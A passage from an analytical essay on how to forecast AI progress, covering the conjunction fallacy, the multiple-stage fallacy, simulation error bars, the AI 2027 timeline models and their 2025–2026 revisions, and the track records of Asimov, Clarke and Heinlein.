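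Rahwan and colleagues warn researchers not to mistake precision for accuracy when they have so many answers. If 40 million decisions were independent, the standard error of a 50% result would be 0.5 ÷ √40,000,000, or about 0.008 percentage points. That figure accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for the possibility that people would behave differently with a real car or that the real technology will be different. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they would feel about nanotechnology that boosted their mental abilities, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Attitudes can also change, as they did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

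They therefore advise researchers to choose technologies that have at least a small-scale prototype, show their effects within the length of an experiment, and cause moderate changes. They recommend studying narrow uses of AI, such as medical triage, instead of scenarios that would transform civilisation. The advice is sensible, but it excludes the future that AI 2027 and its critics are arguing about. Volunteers can't easily act as they would in a world where almost everything has changed.

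Experiments could still test individual steps of a scenario. Some studies from about a decade ago found that people cooperated less with benevolent machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's overseers must decide whether to stop using an untrustworthy system. Researchers could give volunteers a small version of that choice and vary how far behind a rival is. The scenario would have suggested the question, but the results would be better evidence of how people act under competitive pressure than a novelist's guess.

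### Letting other people make the moves

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than experiments so that participants can respond to one another. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, 2020) presents a game for training AI developers and policy professionals and for exploring how AI might develop. Kokotajlo's team used similar exercises while writing AI 2027.

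A game has an advantage over a story because no single person controls the plot. If one player restricts chip exports, another might respond by taking over its country's AI companies, and both could end up worse off although each move seemed sensible. A lone writer has to invent both moves and may choose whichever reply suits the ending. Officials who play can also discover, with little at stake, that they don't know who would have the authority to shut a system down.

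The results of these games can't be read as probabilities. If seven games out of ten end in a race to superintelligence, that doesn't mean a real race is 70% likely, because the players may be bolder than real leaders or bored with diplomacy. The designers also have to decide how fast AI improves in the game, so they build a forecast into the rules before play begins, whether they allow superintelligence by the sixth turn or not at all.

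## Whether detail makes a picture of the future better or worse

People who write scenarios or design games about AI have to fill in details that nobody knows, such as which country steals a company's model and in which month. Adding such a detail nearly always makes the whole prediction less probable, and can never make it more probable. Yet psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one. Someone can accept both points and still think the detail is worth including.

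### Ten steps at 90%

The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. For a scenario with ten equally likely steps, the result depends heavily on the figure for each step:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
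| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Each figure should be the chance of that step given the steps before it. If thieves take an AI model in the third step and the government tightens security in the fourth, the fourth figure should be the chance of tighter security after a theft, which is much higher than the chance in an ordinary month. A long story therefore loses little probability if each event makes the next almost inevitable, but it loses a lot if the writer keeps adding events that could easily have gone another way.

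### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals allow for this. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

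All the forecasters chose from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. These are geometric means, which suit figures that differ by factors of ten or more. The longer prediction can't be more probable, because any year with both events also has a break in relations. The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

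Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people start from the easier question of how likely a break would be if Russia did invade. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together. This is supported by a study in which students read about Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% made the same error. So about half of the error seems to come from the link between age and heart attacks, and scenario writers work hard to supply such links.

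Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Other students read about Mr. P., a businessman under police investigation, and ranked what the police might find by how likely it was. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, although the added motive rules out killings from revenge or in self-defence. A story that explains why an AI would kill everyone probably also seems more likely to readers than a bare statement that it might.

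The two averages in the Istanbul study can't both be right, but the study doesn't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the short question may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the longer question reminded the other group of a real danger. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the lesson to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite one adds to a prediction. People who read a scenario about AI are usually in the same position as the group that saw the longer question, because nobody has asked them to estimate the bare outcome first.

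### Canada's futures add up to 158%

If people miss dangers because they haven't thought of them, imagining more futures ought to help. Scenario consultants sell the exercise to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years measuring the accuracy of political experts' predictions, tried it on some of those experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*.

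The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the experiments for Econlib (2006). Tetlock had the experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and many paths for the Japanese economy. Before this exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards the experts thought every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The exercise also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

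The scenario exercise most misled open-minded experts working in their own specialty. Tetlock calls open-minded, self-critical experts "foxes" and those with one big theory "hedgehogs". His main finding, which LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* also reports, is that foxes predict better. But hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

The Canada exercise is the strongest evidence against using scenarios to estimate probabilities, but the probabilities adding up to 158% should count for more than the loss of accuracy. The loss of accuracy might be partly bad luck, since the same exercise would have looked like good preparation if Canada had broken up. The total is wrong whatever happens to Canada, because the probabilities should add up to 100%. An expert can divide every figure by 1.58, which turns a 30% estimate into 19%, but that won't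 restore the original judgement if the exercise raised the estimates for vivid outcomes more than the others.

Even a few minutes of imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, those who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record.

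Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference. An event may therefore seem more likely just because it is easy to picture, even without an explanation of its causes. In a later review, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that merely specifying a future event makes people think it more likely. They report that the bias is particularly strong when people imagine or explain the event before judging its likelihood, and readers of a long scenario do both repeatedly.

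A single story also hides the alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes reached through one chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Good-story bias makes this worse, because writers also choose the chain that makes the best story.

### What the detail is for

The best defence of a detailed scenario is that it can be useful even if not all of it happens. Suppose a story contains ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, but its conclusion needs only three of them. The whole story has a probability of about 0.1%, but the three details the conclusion needs have a 12.5% chance of all being right. The story represents every version of events in which those three hold, whatever happens with the other seven. Hanson relies on this when he expects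 *The Age of Em* to be useful even though events almost certainly won't match it exactly.

The defence works only if the writer says beforehand which three details matter. Otherwise the writer can dismiss any detail that turns out wrong as decoration. Climate researchers have had some practice at separating the details that matter from the decoration. Morgan, an expert on risk analysis, recalls in his slides that the influential SRES emissions scenarios came with elaborate storylines and that "virtually no one made use of most of that detail". Most climate modellers only needed plausible paths for future emissions. He welcomed a later set of scenarios that supplied such paths, then complained that people were trying to add details to those too.

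Detail can also expose a contradiction, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors found while writing AI 2027. In one of the Canadian futures that Tetlock describes, Quebec secedes while the Maritime provinces stay united with Ontario. Because Quebec lies between them, a writer continuing the story has to explain how people and goods will cross it, and will either invent a treaty or drop the idea. Writing only "Canada breaks up" would not reveal this problem. Finding a contradiction is worth more than the probability lost by adding a few details, because a contradictory story has zero probability. But the writer gets this benefit while drafting, and could remove the details before asking readers how likely the outcome is.

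The third defence is that vague claims can't be scored. *Machines will change everything* will never be wrong, and nobody can learn from it. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about inflation. A forecast of 6% to 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to contain the true figure. They suggest multiplying how informative a statement would be if true by the probability that it is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the narrow forecast would be twice as informative as the wide one, and that they have a 60% and a 95% chance of being right. The narrow forecast then scores 1.2 and the wide one 0.95. Narrowing the range further will eventually lower the score, since a forecast of exactly 7.31% is almost sure to be wrong.

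Critics should score a scenario's claims one at a time. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten unrelated claims at 90% each expects about nine to come true, but has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. One wrong detail is therefore poor evidence against the forecaster, and the failure of the complete story is hardly stronger evidence.

### Nate Silver's six stages

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a long story can make the story seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, with at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, says that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of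 the nomination. With two stages left, Silver's figures implied a chance of at most 25%.

Yudkowsky thinks a writer can make almost anything, including things that do happen, look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki article adds that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may find such arguments especially persuasive.

The first error is to treat the stages as independent, when passing one is evidence that the candidate will pass the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate has deep support, which gives him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he has shallow support, which gives him a 40% chance. His overall chance of passing the first stage is 45%. Multiplying 45% across all six stages gives 0.8%, but his chance of passing them all is actually 5.7%. If he passes the first four, the chance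 that his support is deep rises from 10% to 74%, and his chance of passing the last two is 64%, not the 20% that simple multiplication gives. Silver may therefore have been roughly right about the number in August and still have been wrong about what March would look like.

People also list steps that aren't necessary. An AI takeover story might include the theft of a model, but an AI could take over without a theft, so multiplying by the theft's probability makes the estimate for takeover too low. People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. If each of ten steps really has a 99% chance, the outcome has about a 90% chance, but a cautious person who never goes above 90% for a step will get at most 35%. Each added step lowers the estimate further, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by listing more steps.

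Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology". He took his worst example from the blogger jefftk, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replies that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, that he wanted cryonics to work, and that he had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He admits that it's hard to imagine yourself in a world where every earlier step has already gone right.

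Jefftk thinks the method is generally a good one, and his best example is the conversion funnel. Companies estimate how many people will get through each step towards some goal, multiply the figures, and get much better results than if they guess the total directly. But a company can watch thousands of people at each step, while nobody has watched AI takeover attempts succeed or fail at any step. The multiplication is sound, but the example doesn't show that anyone can guess the inputs.

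Some experimental evidence supports splitting a question into parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. This fell to 31% when students were first asked for the percentage of men over 55, and to 11% when they were also asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. This suggests that forecasters could avoid some errors about AI by estimating each step separately, as the number of possible futures out of 1,000 in which it happens.

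On AI takeover, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low answers. Its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. Estimates can also be too high. If there are 20 independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If vivid stories push the estimate for each route up to 5%, the answer becomes 64%. Tetlock's experts seem to have overestimated in this way. Someone who gets a low figure by multiplying stages should therefore also try combining routes, and be suspicious of both figures if they are far apart.

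### One working path is enough

Exploratory engineers can add any amount of detail without weakening their conclusion, as long as they claim only that something is possible. The exact dimensions of Drexler's diamond gear help his case, because other people can use them to check whether it would turn. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios are useful for showing that an outcome is feasible.

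A design is also a conjunction, because all its essential parts have to work. If a machine has ten such parts, each with a 90% chance of working, the machine has a 35% chance of working, the same as the chance that a story with ten steps at 90% comes true. But the engineer can change the design. If each part has three independent options, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten parts have a working option is 99%. A forecaster can't swap an unlikely event for a likelier one, because the forecaster is predicting what people will do, not what they could do.

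The protection disappears once the engineer adds a date. For example, a forecast that Binder's yearly doubling will have begun by 2035 also needs AGI, reinvestment and government permission. If we invent probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50% for these, each given the ones before, the forecast has at most a 15% chance of being right, and more careful industrial tables can't raise that limit. Readers may not notice the change from "could" to "will", because a good description of a factory makes it easy to picture.

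### An experiment on AI scenarios

Researchers could measure how much of this applies to stories about AI. They would need about 40 questions whose answers will be known within two years, such as whether one government will publicly accuse another of stealing a leading AI model. For each question, writers would produce two equally detailed stories, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't.

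The researchers would then randomly assign forecasters to four groups. The first would see only the question. The second would also read one of the two stories, chosen by a coin toss so that the writers' opinions couldn't make stories in general look more or less accurate. The third would read the same claims and calculations as a numbered list, with no characters or scenes. The fourth would see the question, estimate the steps on each route they could think of, and combine the results.

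Suppose individual estimates typically vary by 20 percentage points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points. By the usual formula, they need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5², or about 250 people in each group. If they want to measure accuracy, adding more people wouldn't make up for having few questions, because all the answers to a question are judged against the same event.

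If the second group's estimates moved towards whichever ending the coin had chosen, and became less accurate than the first group's, the critics would be right that detail misleads readers. If the list had the same effect, the claims themselves would be the problem, not the storytelling. To test whether detail helps writers, the researchers could give other volunteers a short plan for an AI treaty with a hidden flaw, such as inspections that begin before anyone has trained the inspectors. Half would turn the plan into a story and half would list objections, and the researchers would count how many in each half found the flaw. Stories could easily make readers' probability estimates worse but still help writers find flaws. In that case, scenario teams should keep writing them but ask for probabilities before anyone reads them.

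Scenario writers and their critics would have to agree on the stories and the scoring in advance, since neither would trust a test the other had designed. This is called adversarial collaboration, and Tetlock and seven co-authors explored its limits in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

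## Whether error bars deserve trust

Scenario teams that ask readers for probabilities usually publish their own, often as a median date with a range around it. Exploratory engineers in Drexler's tradition use safety factors instead. A range is a much stronger claim than a safety factor, so it needs more justification.

An engineer adding a safety factor only has to know which direction of error is dangerous and roughly how large the error could be. Suppose a design depends on three figures, and each might be three times worse than the engineer thinks. A safety factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) covers the case in which all three are that bad at once, and the engineer doesn't need to know how likely that case is. Someone forecasting a date has no safe direction in which to err, so they have to say how likely each size of error is and whether errors in different inputs tend to occur together.

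### Multiplying three guesses

Forecasters often build a range by simulation. They replace each input with a distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. A computer draws a random value for each input, uses a formula to calculate an answer from those values, and records it. After 10,000 repetitions, it sorts the answers and drops the lowest 500 and the highest 500, and the remaining answers span the 90% range.

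Suppose someone wants to estimate how much work a company's AI systems could do in 2030, measured in human workers. They could multiply the number of chips by the number of copies of the AI each chip can run and by the speed of each copy relative to a person. Their central guesses are a million chips, one copy per chip and ten times human speed, which gives 10 million workers (all the figures are invented). Each guess has a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, so the range for chips is about 320,000 to 3.2 million. Each distribution is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

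If the three errors are independent, they will seldom all be large and in the same direction. On a logarithmic scale, each range is one power of ten wide, and the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. That is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 powers of ten. Since 10^1.73 is about 54, the combined range covers a factor of about 54, from 1.4 million workers to 73 million.

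If the errors move together, perhaps because the same optimism about the AI industry lies behind all three guesses, the range is 1,000-fold, from 320,000 to 320 million workers. Errors can also cancel. Running a copy faster takes more hardware, so if every gain in speed reduces the number of copies in proportion, only the uncertainty about chips remains, and the range is tenfold. The same three guesses can therefore produce a range of 10-fold, 54-fold or 1,000-fold, depending on how the forecaster thinks the errors are related.

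An engineer who wanted only a cautious minimum could divide the central estimate by 32 to get about 320,000 workers, the bottom of the widest range. That would be a reasonable lower bound no matter how the errors are related.

### Uncertainty about the formula

All of these ranges assume that the formula is right. If thousands of AI copies get in each other's way, or if half the chips sit idle, multiplying the three numbers will give the wrong answer even when all three are correct. This is called model uncertainty, and the simulation omits it unless someone adds it. Running the simulation more times wouldn't help, because every run uses the same formula.

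Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early attempt to forecast advanced AI in this way. Her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. One anchor was the computation a human brain does by adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra spread her probability over six anchors and kept about 10% for the possibility that training would need more than any of them. After she added forecasts of chip prices, better algorithms and spending, her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

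The span of 17 powers of ten mostly covers uncertainty about one input, the amount of computation needed. The report assumed that once a company could afford enough computation, it would have the AI. Someone who thought that other obstacles would take decades to overcome could accept every anchor and still reject the date. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". An arrival that early would have been near the edge of what her 2020 forecast allowed, though she was describing a naive implication of the evidence, not her median forecast.

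### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027 based its forecast on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast extrapolates the horizon until it is long enough for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder in the same team's later forecasts.

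Titotal, a computational physicist, examined the simulation code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The code was only about 300 lines long, which titotal notes is "not necessarily a bad thing". Much of the critique concerns a superexponential growth curve used in some of the simulation runs, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who had also tried the code recalls setting this curve's probability to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missing several problems that titotal later found.

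Error bars on the present time horizon make little difference to a superexponential forecast, while the choice of curve makes a great deal. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Today's horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so an AI that can manage one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage a full day's work. With ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes five months, the weaker AI would be about 15 doublings, or more than six years, behind.

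A reasonable argument for some acceleration is that a person who can run a five-year project probably needs few new skills to run a ten-year one, so the later doublings might be easier for an AI too. But this doesn't establish that each doubling should be 10% faster, rather than 3% or 20%. At 3% the infinite horizon is almost 14 years away, and at 20% it is about two. A year later, Lifland was still discussing when time horizons go infinite, in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

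Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available. He thought it was better to show where the dates came from, even with a flawed model, so that others could criticise it and build on it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. A forecaster who had read a draft of the critique was struck that some of the parameters that most affected the model's results had no error bars.

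*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to how closely a model's curves should match past data, and finds the critic, titotal, too strict in several places. A poor match is a good reason to reject a curve, but a good match is weaker evidence for it, because an exponential and a gently superexponential curve can both fit a few years of noisy data and still give forecasts a decade apart.

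The forecasters also disagreed with each other and with their own model. The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others expected.

### Four revisions in eleven months

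At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. In January 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, following The Guardian, reported the later forecast as an expert postponing the end of the world.

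The team has since moved its dates earlier three times:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Here an automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that the company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the forecasts moved further than the table shows.

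Some of the April revision came from new data and some from judgement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If we assume for illustration that the horizon was then one hour, that a working year has 2,000 hours and that growth is exponential, an automated coder is 69 months away with the old figures and 44 with the new ones. Two reasonable changes of opinion about the inputs therefore shorten the forecast by about two years.

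A forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared his own medians with those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely and corrected himself, remarking that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Published medians rarely come with this useful information about how stable they are. If someone's median can move by a year in an afternoon, the ends of their range are probably no more stable.

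### How the August forecast worked

By August the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

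Their simplest uplift model has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model takes the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Changing one guess at a time shows which of them matter:

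| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | 25 | September 2028 |

All the alternatives come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The uplift of 4 is the average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. The 1.04 is the low end of the range a METR study found, which was 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Since nobody has settled whether AI makes programmers 4% faster or four times as fast, a forecast with error bars of only a few months would be hard to believe.

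The inputs also share a source. Kokotajlo's doubling time rests partly on Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If employees exaggerate, and do so more as the tools get more exciting, estimates of both the present uplift and its growth are too high, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this by choosing a lower uplift and a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

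He was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue produced nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three independent measurements would. All three methods use the same forecast of computing power and algorithmic progress, and the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admit they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

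Brendan Halstead made the team's clearest allowance for model uncertainty. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Those numbers would follow from an 80% chance that the model is roughly right and, if it's wrong, a 20% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035 (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%). Halstead didn't give this breakdown, and others would fit. Stating one would let readers debate whether a one-in-five chance of the model being wrong is high enough.

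The error bars may not deserve trust, given what the team had recently found. Until that summer, the model had ignored the time it takes to retrain an AI after someone improves its algorithms, which made very fast progress look too likely. The team had also never agreed on whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members assumed they did not. The team decided that all its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. The published error bars now exclude the chance of a pause, so a reader who wants to know when something will actually happen has to add it.

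### Anthropic's doubled pace

The November revision followed a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The report's central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers also judged that the pace of progress itself had about doubled but, as Lifland and colleagues report, they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

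The judged range is rightly wider than the 95% interval, which covers noise in the scores, because it also has to allow for the scores being a poor measure of progress. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with progress only twice as fast, unless they exaggerated or most of the time saved did little to improve the models. Few outsiders can judge, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra also wanted much more concrete evidence.

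Kokotajlo and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Depending on the forecaster, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI matching top human experts at virtually all mental work would arrive before 2028. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, Kokotajlo had earlier given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that people who greatly revised their views should have done so months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he adds that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

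Other critics dispute what the benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that real research is far messier than benchmark tasks, that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it, and that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds that AI's horizon is shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, by a factor of about two or three, but sees no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. It reports that on programming tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, AI's horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, when the writer had expected about four times.

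Together these figures imply that an AI's time horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on the most convenient tasks than on typical office tasks. That is between five and six doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes four months. Anyone who extrapolates a time horizon has chosen a type of task, and that choice alone can shift the forecast date by as much as the error bars on the growth rate.

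### How far co-authors disagree

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, published his own forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps some probability for later dates in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

In November Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. That milestone is harder than Alexander's, so it should be less likely by any given date. METR's report came out between the two forecasts and probably accounts for part of the gap. In June Alexander also thought that nobody, himself included, knew how fast AI would progress once it began improving itself.

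When careful forecasters disagree about similar events, the narrower ranges deserve the least trust. Suppose one group gives an event an 80% chance by 2035 and another gives it 20%. If they disagree this way over many questions, at least one group's probabilities are wrong, because the events can't happen both 80% and 20% of the time. A reader with no reason to prefer either group would say 50%, and would have a wider range of dates than either. Alexander's range is wide partly because he gives some weight to the views of people he thinks are mistaken.

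### Correcting a number

The best defence of error bars is that people can correct a wrong number, which they can't do with a wrong mood. When Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, readers could see what had changed, check it against METR's data and work out how much it moved the date. His reaction to the November report, that he was "scared, sad, and angry", may have been appropriate, but nobody can check it for mistakes. His earlier 4% is more useful because it shows how surprised he should have been.

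The critic Alex Wennerberg (2026) complains in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that researchers bury the possibility of extinction under "dry qualifiers" and charts, which makes it hard to believe that they mean it. He may be right about how readers react, but a more forceful warning would not be more accurate. The better complaint is that people can correct a number only if they can see the evidence behind it, and Anthropic's redactions prevented that in November.

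Good calibration would justify trusting the ranges, but demonstrating it takes many results. Suppose a team publishes 20 independent 90% ranges. If the team is well calibrated, the chance that five or more miss is only about 4%. If its ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time, that chance is about 76%, so 20 results would usually reveal the overconfidence. The arrival of an automated coder provides only one result, and it may come too late to help. Forecasters could test their calibration on the inputs sooner by publishing ranges every quarter for coding uplift, revenue and benchmark growth, then scoring them.

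Forecasts that assume no slowdown are harder to score, because if governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. Skill at ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones like these. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that such systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

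Even if the forecasts were scored every quarter, the results would not be independent. A surprise like the acceleration at Anthropic could push uplift, revenue and benchmark growth outside their ranges in the same quarter, and a quiet quarter could keep them all inside. Twenty correlated results may provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones, so it would probably take several years of scores to learn how far to trust the error bars.

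## Which method has predicted better

Nobody has scored novelists, exploratory engineers and scenario writers on the same questions. People have scored some of them separately, using different rules and over periods from a few months to half a century. Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios have done best so far, but they covered only the next few years. Three famous science fiction writers got somewhat less than half of their long-range predictions right. Exploratory engineers have made so few dated predictions that they have almost no record to judge.

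### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein were the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. The research group Arb collected 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and worked with contractors to score hundreds of predictions. The scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) to 5 (no trend to go on). In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the writers' predictions to be not great but not terrible.

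Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He leaves out the ambiguous ones when he calculates how often each writer was right. The last column treats them as failures instead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
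| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

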